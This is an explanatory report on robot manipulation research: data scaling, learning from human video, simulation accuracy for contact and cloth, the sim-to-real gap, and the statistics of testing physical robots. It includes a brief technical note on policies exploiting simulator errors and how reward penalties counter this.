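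The same additional recordings helped or hurt depending on how the model learned from them. This supports both the view that data limits progress and the view that algorithms do, because the extra data helped only after the method changed. The labels also added information, since people had to score the recordings and mark the mistakes.

A single general model performed worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry when its training data left out the robots' own practice runs. With those runs, it matched specialist models that had each used reinforcement learning on one task, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster than they did. Some of the benefit of practice can therefore pass from one model to another.

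### Skills in new combinations

The strongest argument for collecting broad data is that a robot might learn to combine old skills in new ways, so nobody would have to record every task. In its announcement of *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence claims the "first signs of compositional generalization".

In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings. It had learned folding on smaller, lighter arms, where operators tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the large arms it gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited their shape better. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators also trying the task on those arms for the first time.

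The robot needed help with longer tasks. It couldn't toast a bagel on request, but it could follow a person's step-by-step instructions. Ai and colleagues then used records of this coaching to train a second policy to give the instructions. The robot could then do several such tasks alone about as well as with a human coach, and nobody had to steer it through the movements.

Robots are still less reliable on new tasks. Success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Some tasks counted as new may not be, because the dataset is too large for the company to be sure what it contains, as the air fryer test showed. To see whether variety helped, Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks. This hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random 20% did,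 so varied data seems to help more than the same amount of typical data.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers adapt its latest models and run them on their own robots. Customers can now test the models' abilities independently, but repeating the scaling experiments would also require the training data.

### Learning from video of people

Video of people is the cheapest way to get varied data, but its benefits have been uneven. *EgoVLA* (2025) describes a model that learned from head-camera video and then performed well with limited robot data, but couldn't control a robot without any. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, reports that human data helped more when the model had already trained on more varied robot data. In a test with eggs, more varied robot data didn't help the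 robot generalize, but adding recordings of people doing the task helped significantly.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of scale most carefully. It trained a VLA and a world-action model on between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of human video, keeping the robot data and the number of training updates the same.

| Measure | VLA | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
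| Fall in wrist-position error, physical robot data | 20.2% | 18.8% |
| Fall in wrist-position error, simulated robot data | 14.6% | 9.6% |
| Simulated success with 1% of the video | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| Simulated success with all the video | 43.8% | 45.4% |

A hundredfold increase in video therefore cut the error by at most a fifth. If the error follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.05, and halving the error would take more than a million times as much video. This probably understates the value of video, because the models weren't trained for longer on the larger datasets. The increase in success amounts to 13 or 14 more completed tasks in 240 attempts, so either gain could be due to chance.

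Finger movements showed no consistent improvement. Yuan and colleagues suspect that software can't estimate small finger movements accurately enough from video, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. If so, a robot could learn from more video where to put its hand but not how to move its fingers.

Variety again seemed to matter more than quantity. When Yuan and colleagues used video from a single source instead of a similar amount from several, the error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high. They caution that robot supervision also differed between the two versions, so variety may not explain the whole gap. Model size had mixed effects. Increasing the VLA's underlying network from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters didn't make extra video more useful, but the world-action model benefited much less from extra video when they replaced its 14-billion-parameter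 video network with a weaker one of 5 billion.

These results look much worse than Generalist's, although both rely on recordings of people. One likely reason is that Generalist's workers wear pincers, which a robot's gripper can imitate almost exactly, whereas a bare hand has no exact robot equivalent. Training methods can reduce the mismatch. *EgoWAM* (2026) found that copying human motions directly can make a robot worse, because it learns movements it can't perform. The robot benefited more consistently from large amounts of human data when it also learned to predict how the scene changes.

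### Why robot models use so little computing power

Companies use relatively little computing power to train robot models, though one would expect them to use a lot if they had plenty of useful data. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest manipulation models use about 1% of the computing power of leading models in other fields. That estimate overstates the computing devoted to robotics, because it includes what went into the language or vision network on which each robot model was built. In a subset that Epoch AI examined, the largest training run specifically for robots took about 10^23 operations, while the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or 5,000 times as many.

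Many of the companies that make the strongest manipulation models also train much larger models for other purposes, so they could afford to spend more on computing power for robots. Epoch AI infers that something stops them from using more of it productively, and suggests that the causes are scarce data and limited hardware. If those limits eased, companies could redirect a lot of existing computing power to robots, and progress might be sudden.

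That inference is plausible but not conclusive. Epoch AI left out many models, including Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate how much training they received. Robots also have to react quickly, which favors small networks. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, and Ai and colleagues trained it to cope with delays of up to 0.24 seconds. A much larger network would need faster chips to respond in time. Generalist's finding about small models suggests that this limit on network size could become a constraint as datasets grow.

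The blogger ameliakmichael argued in August 2026 that scaling laws might also underestimate progress if general-purpose AI models become able to control robots themselves or find much better ways to train them. Scaling laws are fitted to results from existing methods, so they can't predict the effect of a new one.

### What a factory needs beyond 99%

A robot that folds a box every 12.1 seconds would fold about 5,950 in a 20-hour day. At 99% success, it would fail about 60 times a day, and somebody would have to deal with each failure. At 99.9%, which warehouse picking robots may already reach, it would fail about six times a day. Generalist AI acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task the company has tried, and that some jobs require higher success rates or speeds.

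The company's long demonstrations give a rough idea of how reliable the robot is. It packed 100 phones in a row without human intervention, but a robot that needs help with 3% of phones would still manage such a run about once in 20 tries. Packing 1,800 blocks in a row is much better evidence, and suggests that the robot needs help with fewer than about 0.2% of blocks, though blocks are much simpler to handle than most things in a factory.

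Collecting more of the same data may be an inefficient way to remove the remaining failures. If the failure rate followed a power law with an exponent of 0.2, reducing it from 1% to 0.1% would take 100,000 times as much data. With an exponent of 0.5, it would take 100 times as much. Practice on the job could be more efficient, because the robot would collect examples of the situations where it fails. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a reinforcement learning method that speeds up precise tasks with only a few hours of practice data.

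## Whether simulation can stand in for the physical world

Robots can practice far faster in a simulator than in reality. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, describes an NVIDIA simulator that ran 16,384 copies of a hand on one graphics processor, at a combined 150,000 steps a second. At 60 steps per simulated second, that is about 40 minutes of practice every real second. If simulated practice were as useful as physical practice, computing power could replace most physical data, and automated researchers would depend much less on physical robots.

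Goldberg accepts that simulated data works well for robots that fly or walk, but he calls it notoriously unreliable for manipulation. He points out that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

### How a simulator advances by one step

A simulator stores the position and velocity of every object and updates them in small time steps, often of about a millisecond. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe the usual procedure. For a single object of mass m, it looks like this:

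1. Find out which surfaces touch or overlap.
2. Calculate the velocity the object would have without contact: v_free = v + (F/m)Δt, where F is the force from gravity and motors and Δt is the length of the step.
3. Find the contact force f that stops objects from passing through each other, and correct the velocity: v_new = v_free + (f/m)Δt.
4. Move the object: x_new = x + v_new Δt.

The contact-free calculation takes a few microseconds even for a humanoid. Finding the contact force is much harder, because it switches on abruptly. If d is the gap between two surfaces and N is the force pressing them apart, then

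d ≥ 0, N ≥ 0 and d × N = 0.

Surfaces can't overlap, they can push but not pull, and they push only when they touch. Friction can't exceed μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing the surfaces together. The surfaces don't slide until friction reaches that limit, and when they do, friction acts against the motion.

Each contact is separating, sticking or sliding, but which one depends on forces the simulator hasn't calculated yet. Ten contacts have 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations. Simulators avoid checking them one by one by treating all the contact rules as a single mathematical problem, as Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*. That problem can have several solutions, in which case the result depends on the solver.

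A simulator's physical rules are also approximate. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that real friction varies with speed and real materials deform under pressure. Even when the friction law is accurate enough, someone has to supply the right friction coefficient, μ, for each pair of surfaces.

### Why stiff contacts need tiny steps

Many simulators replace the strict ban on overlap with a stiff spring, so that the contact force is k times the overlap. The simplest way to advance such a simulation is an *explicit* method, which calculates the force at the start of a step and holds it constant until the end. Ignoring damping, this is stable only if

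Δt < 2√(m/k).

For a 0.1 kg part on a contact with a stiffness of 10^6 newtons per meter, the limit is 2√(0.1/10^6) seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds.

Suppose the step is 1 millisecond instead, and the part overlaps the table by 0.01 millimeters. The spring pushes with 10 newtons, which accelerates the part at 100 meters per second squared, ignoring gravity. By the end of the step, the part is moving at 0.1 meters per second and has risen 0.1 millimeters, ten times the overlap. It leaves the table with ten times the energy the spring had stored. A one-gram screw would need steps ten times shorter than those for the 0.1 kg part, or about 16,000 steps per second.

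*Implicit* methods use the force at the end of the step, so they stay stable with longer steps. But they must solve equations for all connected objects together, and they tend to damp out real vibrations.

Grasping is especially hard to simulate. Abuelsamen cites a test in which Erez and colleagues closed a simulated arm, modeled on the Shadow hand, around a capsule. The longest time step at which each simulator still kept the capsule in the hand ranged from milliseconds to tens of microseconds, a factor of 500. MuJoCo, the researchers' own simulator, worked with the longest steps and is now among the most widely used in robotics.

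### How simulators soften contact, and what goes wrong

Making the spring softer is an easy way to speed up the example above. Reducing its stiffness from 10^6 to 10^4 newtons per meter allows steps ten times as long, but a finger pressing with 10 newtons then sinks 1 millimeter into the part instead of 0.01 millimeters. If a plug has 0.1 millimeters of clearance, a simulated robot could push it partly through the socket wall and still get credit for inserting it.

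Simulators take several other shortcuts. The examples in the table use a 1-millisecond step where the step matters.

| Shortcut | Resulting error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft contact | Objects overlap | 1 mm at 10 newtons, with a stiffness of 10^4 |
| Simplified friction limit with four corners | Friction is too strong in some directions | Up to 41% too strong, so a sliding cube drifts sideways |
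| Looser rule for sliding contacts | Objects push each other without touching | A gap of 0.05 mm at 0.1 meters per second, if μ is 0.5 |
| Friction that builds up smoothly with speed | Objects creep when they should stay still | About 3 mm in ten seconds, for a typical case described below |
| Stopping the contact calculation early | False forces, or no usable answer | Failure when a 1,000 kg cube rests on a 1-gram cube |

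Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FabricBench*, a set of simulated cloth-handling tests, give a formula for the creep:

v = ε(1 − √(1 − ρ)).

Here ρ is the load as a fraction of the friction limit, and ε is a speed that the developer chooses. If ε is 1 millimeter per second and the load is half the limit, the object slips at 0.29 millimeters per second. Developers can compensate for this slip by setting the friction coefficient μ too high, but then cloth wrapped around a fingertip may stay there when the gripper opens.

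Le Lidec and colleagues regard the softness of contacts in MuJoCo as a numerical trick with no physical purpose, and they found no method that was accurate, robust and fast at once. *CLASH* (2026) accepts that these shortcuts cause errors but argues that simulators generally predict the outcome of a collision well enough for real data to correct the errors that remain.

The choice of simulator and settings can change a result considerably. Abuelsamen describes a set of two-handed grasps that succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator. When other researchers ran the same grasps in MuJoCo with less friction, the success rate was half that, and the fingers sank more than a centimeter into the objects. A policy can also learn to exploit such errors, since training rewards whatever works in the simulator. To discourage this, NVIDIA's software for assembly tasks reduces the reward as the overlap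 between simulated parts approaches a millimeter.

### Cloth, cables and soft objects

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid part. Cloth has no fixed shape, so simulators divide it into a mesh of triangles and track every corner. A T-shirt in *FabricBench* has about 9,000 corners, or 27,000 coordinates. Each triangle resists stretching along the weave, across it and diagonally, and each edge between triangles resists bending. Simulators model a cable as a chain of short segments that resist bending and twisting, and a sponge as a block of small pyramids. Halving the size of the pieces quadruples their number in a cloth and multiplies it by eight in a sponge, and explicit integration methods then also need shorter time steps.

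Finite-element methods calculate the forces inside each piece of the cloth from the material's stiffness. Many robotics simulators instead treat the corners of the pieces as particles and repeatedly shift them until the distances between them are about right. This is stable and easy to program, but the cloth can stretch too far or pass through itself.

Cloth is slow to simulate by either method. In *SimWeaver*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that each 2-millisecond step with one garment takes 4.4 milliseconds to compute. Simulating one second of the garment's motion therefore takes 2.2 seconds, whereas NVIDIA's simulated hands got 40 minutes of practice in one second.

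A cloth simulator also needs the fabric's weight, thickness, friction, bending stiffness and stretch in each direction. Textile laboratories have standard tests for some of these. To measure bending stiffness, for example, a technician slides a strip of fabric over an edge and sees how far it extends before it droops to a set angle. The test requires cutting a sample, which isn't practical for every shirt in a laundry basket, and washing, moisture and wear can change the result. In particle methods, settings such as the distance between particles often don't correspond to anything a laboratory can measure.

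### Simulated cloth next to real cloth

*Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023) tested how closely simulators could match real fabric. Two robot arms held a rag by its corners and either flung it forward or slowly lowered it onto a table and dragged it, while a depth camera recorded the cloth's shape. The researchers ran both tests with three kinds of rag. They then adjusted the settings of four simulators to match each recording as closely as possible, using two search methods for up to 500 rounds each.

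All four simulators did similarly well on the slow movement. On the fast one, MuJoCo and SOFA had about half the error of the other two, but none matched the cloth precisely. Even after fitting, the best simulation of the linen rag differed more from the real linen rag than a real chequered rag did, so the simulators were too inaccurate to capture the difference between two ordinary fabrics. Some of the error may come from the measurement, because the camera couldn't see parts of the cloth hidden behind others.

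Newer simulators are better. For *FabricBench*, Hu and colleagues recorded the movements of two arms as they picked up, held and released a real T-shirt, then replayed the movements 45 times in each of four simulators.

| Simulator | Picked up | Held | Released | Computing per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim, particle method | 3 | 0 | None held | 5.3 ms |
| Newton VBD | 39 | 39 | 0 | 5.6 ms |
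| Newton Style3D | 45 | 45 | 0 | 3.7 ms |
| Newton Style3D with new contact method | 45 | 45 | 45 | 4.8 ms |

In the two older Newton versions, the fingers stayed stuck in the fabric after the gripper opened. The new method checks each whole mesh triangle for contact, instead of only its corners, and lets friction hold the cloth completely still. When the method was changed back to checking only corners, the shirt came off the fingers in just 7 of 20 runs. The new method needed 30% more computing per step than the version it was based on, but less than the other two simulators, so the improvement came mainly from better modelling.

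### Four ways to narrow the gap

A simulator doesn't have to be perfect. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and physical worlds, from the performance a policy loses when it moves from one to the other. A policy that tolerates errors can lose little performance despite a large reality gap.

*Domain randomization* is meant to produce such a policy. Before each attempt, the simulator picks new values for properties such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting. The policy's score is its average across all these variations, so a high score requires movements that work in most of them and, ideally, in the real world.

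The drawback is that a policy may become too cautious. If it can't tell a dry mug from a wet one, it always has to press with the 6 newtons per finger that the wet mug needed, which might crush a paper cup. One solution is to let the policy estimate an object's properties as it works. Abuelsamen describes Hora, a system that rotates objects in a hand and estimates their properties from the last 30 readings of the hand's joints.

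Another remedy, *system identification*, fits the simulator to measurements. Engineers record how a physical robot responds to a series of commands, replay the commands in simulation, and adjust the settings to minimize the total of (x_real − x_sim)² over the recording, where x is a measured position. In a 2025 experiment that Abuelsamen cites, Toru Lin and colleagues repeated this process several times and ranked the resulting simulations by how well they matched the robot. A policy from the best-matching simulation grasped an object in 8 of 10 physical attempts, while one from the worst failed all 10, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even with so few attempts. Fitting works less well for the object in the hand, because the fingers block the camera's view of it. DeXtreme's developers, who built another hand system, couldn't calibrate their physics because their estimates of the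 object's position were already wrong.

Developers can also train on a mix of simulated and physical recordings. In imitation learning, they might minimize α × (error on physical data) + (1 − α) × (error on simulated data), where α is the weight on the physical data. The simulated examples add variety, and the policy learns from the physical examples how real cameras and contacts differ from the simulator's. *CLASH* similarly uses real data to correct a simulator's predictions of collisions.

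World models that learn from recordings of robots don't need equations of contact, so nobody has to enter properties such as the stiffness of a shirt. A policy can practice in a world model by receiving a video frame and choosing a movement. The world model then generates the next frame, and a separate program checks whether the task succeeded. But small errors accumulate from frame to frame, and predictions become unreliable when the policy tries something unlike the recordings. Ordinary video also doesn't record forces, so a world model might show a plug sliding smoothly into a socket where a real one would jam. Because a world model learns from physical recordings, it is better suited to extending a supply of physical data than to replacing it.

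### From OpenAI's cube to today's robot hands

OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, is the best-known success of randomization. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network learned in simulation how to move the fingers. OpenAI started the simulation with a single value for each physical property, and the training software widened a property's range whenever the network did well at the edge of that range. The network got about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

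OpenAI reported that its physical robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube 60% of the time when the solution took 15 turns and 20% of the time when it took 26. The cube had built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. These results were strong evidence that a complicated skill learned in simulation can transfer to a physical robot, but they involved only one special object, and the hand's reliability was modest.

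Training in simulation has since come to need much less time and hardware. In an earlier project, OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a block in 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors. NVIDIA's simulator later reproduced that training in under an hour on one graphics processor. Success on physical robots hasn't improved in proportion. After training in simulation, Toru Lin and colleagues' humanoid passed an object from one hand to the other 52.5% of the time. Another robot, trained without a simulator to imitate people who had steered it with touch feedback, passed a slippery object between its hands 10 times out of 10. The two tests used different objects and hands, so the comparison is rough.

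Researchers have also been moving from simulation toward human demonstrations. In 2023, 13 papers in Abuelsamen's survey trained robot hands in simulation and 4 used human demonstrations. In 2025, 22 of 34 used demonstrations. Cheaper recording equipment probably explains part of the change.

Contact errors may not be the main cause of failed transfers. Abuelsamen found that where researchers had identified a cause, it was usually in the cameras or motors. But none of the surveyed papers reported how far a simulated fingertip sinks into an object while gripping it, so contact errors could easily have gone unnoticed.

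Assembly suits simulation better in one respect, because a factory has exact drawings of its parts. Aljalbout and colleagues list assembly among the tasks for which simulated training has worked on physical robots. But the tolerances are tight, so even a small overlap between simulated parts matters.

### Cloth policies that never practiced on real cloth

The best recent results come from handling cloth, which is surprising because cloth is hard to simulate. In *SimWeaver*, Hu and colleagues trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on 200 simulated demonstrations per task, then tested it 23 times per task on a physical robot. It succeeded 83% of the time at flattening a T-shirt, 87% at putting a snack in a plastic bag and lifting it, 91% at folding a T-shirt, 96% at spreading out silk and 100% at picking up silk. The simulated demonstrations cost about three cents each.

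They also compared simulated with physical training data on the silk-lifting task. Under new table textures, lighting and orientations, a policy trained on 100 physical demonstrations succeeded 13%, 70% and 9% of the time, respectively. The simulation-trained policy succeeded every time, but it had twice as many demonstrations, and only its training had varied the textures and lighting. The test therefore mostly shows how easy it is to add variety in a simulator.

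Hu and colleagues looked up each garment's type of fabric in a library of laboratory measurements and used those values without adjustment, rather than measuring the garment itself. When they stopped varying the colors of the images to imitate differences between their cameras, success fell to zero on all five tasks. *Learning to Fold* (2026), by a prizewinner in a clothes-folding contest, describes a similar sensitivity to how images look. Shrinking the simulated images in two stages instead of one, a change almost invisible to people, significantly reduced the policy's success.

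*RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026), another system trained only in simulation, spins crumpled garments to open them out. On eight unfamiliar real garments, its first-attempt score for how fully the garment was spread out was only 3.3 percentage points lower than in simulation, and its final score was the same. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues had found fast movements the hardest to simulate, but *RotateIt!* adjusts the rotation as it goes, which probably makes up for many errors in the simulated physics.

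Some failures come from differences between simulated and real physics. *Instant-Fold* (2026) reports that the edges of a stiff garment stuck out instead of drooping as they had in simulation, and that clothes slid on a slippery table.

These success rates also depend on easy starting positions. In *FabricBench*, six policies flattened a T-shirt between 70% and 92% of the time when only one sleeve corner was folded over, but between 6% and 14% of the time when all four corners had deep, random folds. Those tests took place inside the simulator, so inaccurate physics can't explain the drop. The policies were trained only on the easy starting position, and a simulator can easily generate harder ones.

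### Why walking transfers better than handling

Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot using several methods of modeling contact. On flat ground with good grip, the robot kept to its target speed about equally well with every method, because its feet mostly stuck where they landed and most of the approximations in these methods do little harm when nothing slides. On slippery ground with bumps of about 10 centimeters, the robot's speed differed significantly between methods.

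Contact is harder to simulate for a robot hand than for a walking robot. Abuelsamen points out that a walking robot makes a few brief contacts with ground far heavier than itself, while a hand keeps many contacts at once, most of them close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. Contact calculations are least reliable under these conditions.

Walking also involves fewer unknown objects. A company can measure its robot's legs once and use the results in every simulation, and the ground varies mainly in slope, roughness and grip. A household robot handles thousands of objects that nobody has measured.

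### Which errors computing could remove

Simulation errors have different remedies, and only some of them require more physical data.

| Source of error | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|
| Long time steps and unfinished contact calculations | More computing power |
| Fingers that stick in cloth, or friction that creeps | Better modelling |
| Camera colors and motor delays | Measuring the robot, then randomizing |
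| How a type of fabric bends and stretches | Measuring samples of that type |
| A wet mug, a starched collar or a worn socket | Measuring that object, or sensing it during the task |
| Microscopic bumps under a sliding bottle | Correcting the movement as it happens |

More computation makes a simulation more accurate only if the model and its settings are right. When Blanco-Mulero and colleagues shortened the time steps, which takes more computation, MuJoCo's simulated cloth matched real cloth much more closely, but the match in Flex and SOFA did not improve and sometimes got worse.

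Automated researchers could probably improve the modelling quickly, since much of that work is mathematics and programming. They would still need some physical experiments to find the mistakes. Hu and colleagues could tell that the older simulators were wrong because a physical gripper had let go of the shirt.

Errors that depend on a particular object are harder to remove in advance. A robot that feels a mug slipping can tighten its grip without knowing the friction coefficient, so good touch sensors would make accurate simulation less important. But the robot has to learn that response somewhere, and simulated touch is still crude. Abuelsamen reviews one simulator of camera-based touch sensors, Taxim, which doesn't model slip.

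## How slowly robots are tested, and why that limits research

Researchers eventually have to run a policy on a physical robot to see how well it works, whether it learned from people, other robots or a simulator. A language model can answer thousands of test questions in minutes, because many copies run at once and a program marks the answers. A robot makes one attempt at a time, and somebody has to watch the attempt, score it and reset the scene. This limits how many ideas a laboratory can try, however quickly people or AI systems come up with them.

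Resetting the scene takes skill. At the Toyota Research Institute, testers see a picture of the desired starting scene laid over the live camera image and move the objects until the two match (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*). Tall objects are hard to line up, food and liquids make a mess, and a sliced apple can't be put back together.

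### Why the same policy gets different scores

Small differences in the set-up can affect results more than differences between policies. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) found that one policy's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points depending on whether a camera and a bin were on the same side or on opposite sides. Lighting changes during the day, gripper pads wear smooth, and cameras get knocked out of place. A laboratory that tests its old policy one week and its new one the next may partly be measuring these changes.

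Test results also depend on the testers' judgment. When a separate group at the Toyota Research Institute rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, it disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded in 2.3% of them. Deciding how long to wait is a bigger problem. One policy turned a mug the right way up in 84% of trials when the tester chose when to stop. When the researchers applied the time limit they used in simulation to the same trials, the success rate fell to 46%.

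A success rate therefore means little to readers who don't know the test conditions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) urges researchers to report those conditions, use several measures of performance and describe how the robot failed.

### How many trials a comparison takes

Even under identical conditions, chance affects the result. Suppose an old policy succeeds 90% of the time and a new one 95%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (80% *power*) and no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of trials per policy is approximately

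n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit and 0.84 to the 80% power. With 0.90 and 0.95, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 trials. At three minutes each, testing both policies takes about 43 hours of robot time.

Showing that a robot is highly reliable takes even longer. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. With one failure, the same conclusion takes about 4,700 trials. Even a robot that succeeds 99.99% of the time has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

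| Goal | Trials | Robot time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 50% from 90% | About 20 per policy | 2 hours |
| Tell 60% from 70% | About 356 per policy | 36 hours |
| Tell 90% from 95% | About 430 per policy | 43 hours |
| Show at least 99.9% | About 3,000 without a failure | 150 hours |

A company could easily spend 43 hours on one important decision. But a paper comparing five policies on ten tasks to this standard would need 21,500 trials, which would take one robot and one tester 27 forty-hour weeks.

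### What 10 to 50 trials can show

Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 prominent papers on robot policies and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true success rates plausibly lie. With 10 trials and a success rate near 50%, that range extends about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026). *Physical AI* calculates that even 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the true rate is probably above 83%.

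Such papers can show that a robot can do something at all, or that a change makes a very large difference. For example, when a robot took a marker out of a bag, the 60-point gain that Yang and colleagues got from touch pads is far too large to be luck. But the apparent 10-point drop when they added a wrist camera to the pads could easily be chance.

Combining results from several tasks gives a more precise average but doesn't show which tasks improved. Repeated trials with the same few objects also reveal little about transfer to new ones. Abuelsamen points out that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on how many objects the researchers tried. Fifty trials with five mugs, for example, cover only five objects. Some researchers acknowledge these limits. *NoTVLA* (2025) describes its 20-trial results on physical robots as sanity checks rather than its main evidence.

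Researchers can learn more from each trial by recording how long a success takes. Arkhangelskiy did this with four policies that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. With 25 to 30 runs per object, timing separated two closely matched pairs of policies that counting successes within a minute could not. The top two policies remained too close to separate. Three different policies came first on the same data, depending on which score Arkhangelskiy used to summarize it.

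In his tests, the best policies took about seven times as long as people steering the same arm by remote control, with failures counted as very long attempts. The arm's hardware was evidently not the reason the policies were so slow.

### The Toyota Research Institute study

Barreiros and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks makes a robot better at a particular one. They pretrained a large behavior model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Roughly a third came from their own collection of 532 tasks, and the rest from public datasets. They then fine-tuned the model on one task at a time and compared it with a policy of the same design trained only on that task.

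They ran about 1,800 trials on physical two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each combination of task, policy and conditions usually got 50 physical trials or 200 simulated ones. The easiest physical tasks included putting a kiwi in the middle of a table. Harder ones, absent from pretraining, included fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, and coring and slicing an apple, which could take three minutes.

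The testers did not know which policy was running. They ran every policy, in random order, on each starting scene before moving to the next, so a change in the light would affect all the policies about equally. On the long tasks they also recorded milestones, such as coring the apple, to distinguish a policy that nearly finished from one that did nothing. The researchers made their statistical tests stricter when they compared more than two policies, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false result.

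The fine-tuned model did better than the single-task policies on average, in both simulation and reality. On individual tasks, the advantage was often too small to establish.

| Tasks | Fine-tuned model clearly better | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks in simulation, normal conditions | 3 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Familiar tasks in simulation, changed lighting, colors and cameras | 10 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
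| New, long tasks on physical robots, by success rate | 2 of 5 | None |
| New, long tasks on physical robots, by milestones | 4 of 5 | None |

Pretraining therefore helped most when conditions changed. It also reduced the task-specific data needed. Overall, the fine-tuned model needed a third to a fifth as much as a single-task policy, and it set a breakfast table better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. Performance in simulation rose steadily as the researchers added pretraining data. But without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was not consistently better than single-task policies.

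This is some of the best evidence that data from other tasks helps, because the design of the network stayed the same. Its main weakness is that the researchers did not repeat the training to see how much results vary between runs. They also discovered after the trials that a programming error had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so they tested a corrected model only in simulation, where it did about as well as the original in normal conditions and better in changed ones. With a language model, they could have repeated every test automatically.

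Barreiros and colleagues found that choices such as how to scale the data often mattered more than changes to the architecture or algorithm. They also warn of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise." Their own 50 trials were too few to detect small effects. On the study's website, they say that 50 trials generally leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 points wide.

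### Stopping early

Stopping a comparison early because one policy is far ahead after 20 trials makes an ordinary statistical test less reliable, because each check of the results is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Five evenly spaced checks raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, avoid this by spreading the 5% risk over a maximum number of trials that the tester sets in advance. After each pair of trials, the tester compares the two policies' running totals of successes with limits calculated beforehand, and either stops or continues. In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded 56% and 92% of the time over 50 trials each, and the method would have identified the better one after 19 to 23 trials each. But when two policies put a carrot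 on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, 100 trials each were not enough to decide between them.

Early stopping saves the most time when the answer is fairly obvious. One method needed up to 32% fewer trials than other valid early-stopping methods, which is useful but won't cut weeks of testing to hours. Later, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extended such methods to scores that give partial credit, and *AnyRank* (2026) extended them to rankings of several policies.

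### Sharing tests between laboratories

Another approach is to spread testing over many laboratories. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recruited testers at seven universities with the same type of robot arm. Each tester chose a scene and a task, then ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which. The tester scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and said which one did better.

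A statistical model turned these preferences into a ranking. In its basic form, each policy has a strength θ, and

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

If A is stronger by 1.1, for example, it wins about 75% of the time. Atreya and colleagues also estimated task difficulty, because a task that neither policy can do is little help in judging which is better.

RoboArena checked its ranking by running all seven policies on every task the testers had chosen, 4,284 runs in all. About 100 paired comparisons were enough to come close to this full ranking. A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks matched the full ranking less well, probably because the test covered too little variety. The comparison somewhat favors RoboArena, since the full ranking used the same scenes and testers.

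Shared testing is also poorly suited to changing one condition at a time, and a ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough to use. Abuelsamen notes that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams left assigned comparisons unfinished, which could bias the ranking if they abandoned them selectively.

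### Robots that reset their own scenes

Robots can do some of the resetting themselves. After one policy moves a block into a bowl, another can take it out, while a separate network classifies the attempt as a success or failure from the camera image. A laboratory can then run tests overnight. The trials are physical, so the rankings of policies should match those from ordinary testing unless the network makes mistakes or the robot keeps putting things back in the same few places. Results can still vary, and Abuelsamen reports that a variation of 10% either way is considered natural in AutoEval, an automated testing system.

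This works best for actions a robot can easily undo, such as opening a drawer. It is much harder with crumpled shirts, spilled cereal and sliced apples.

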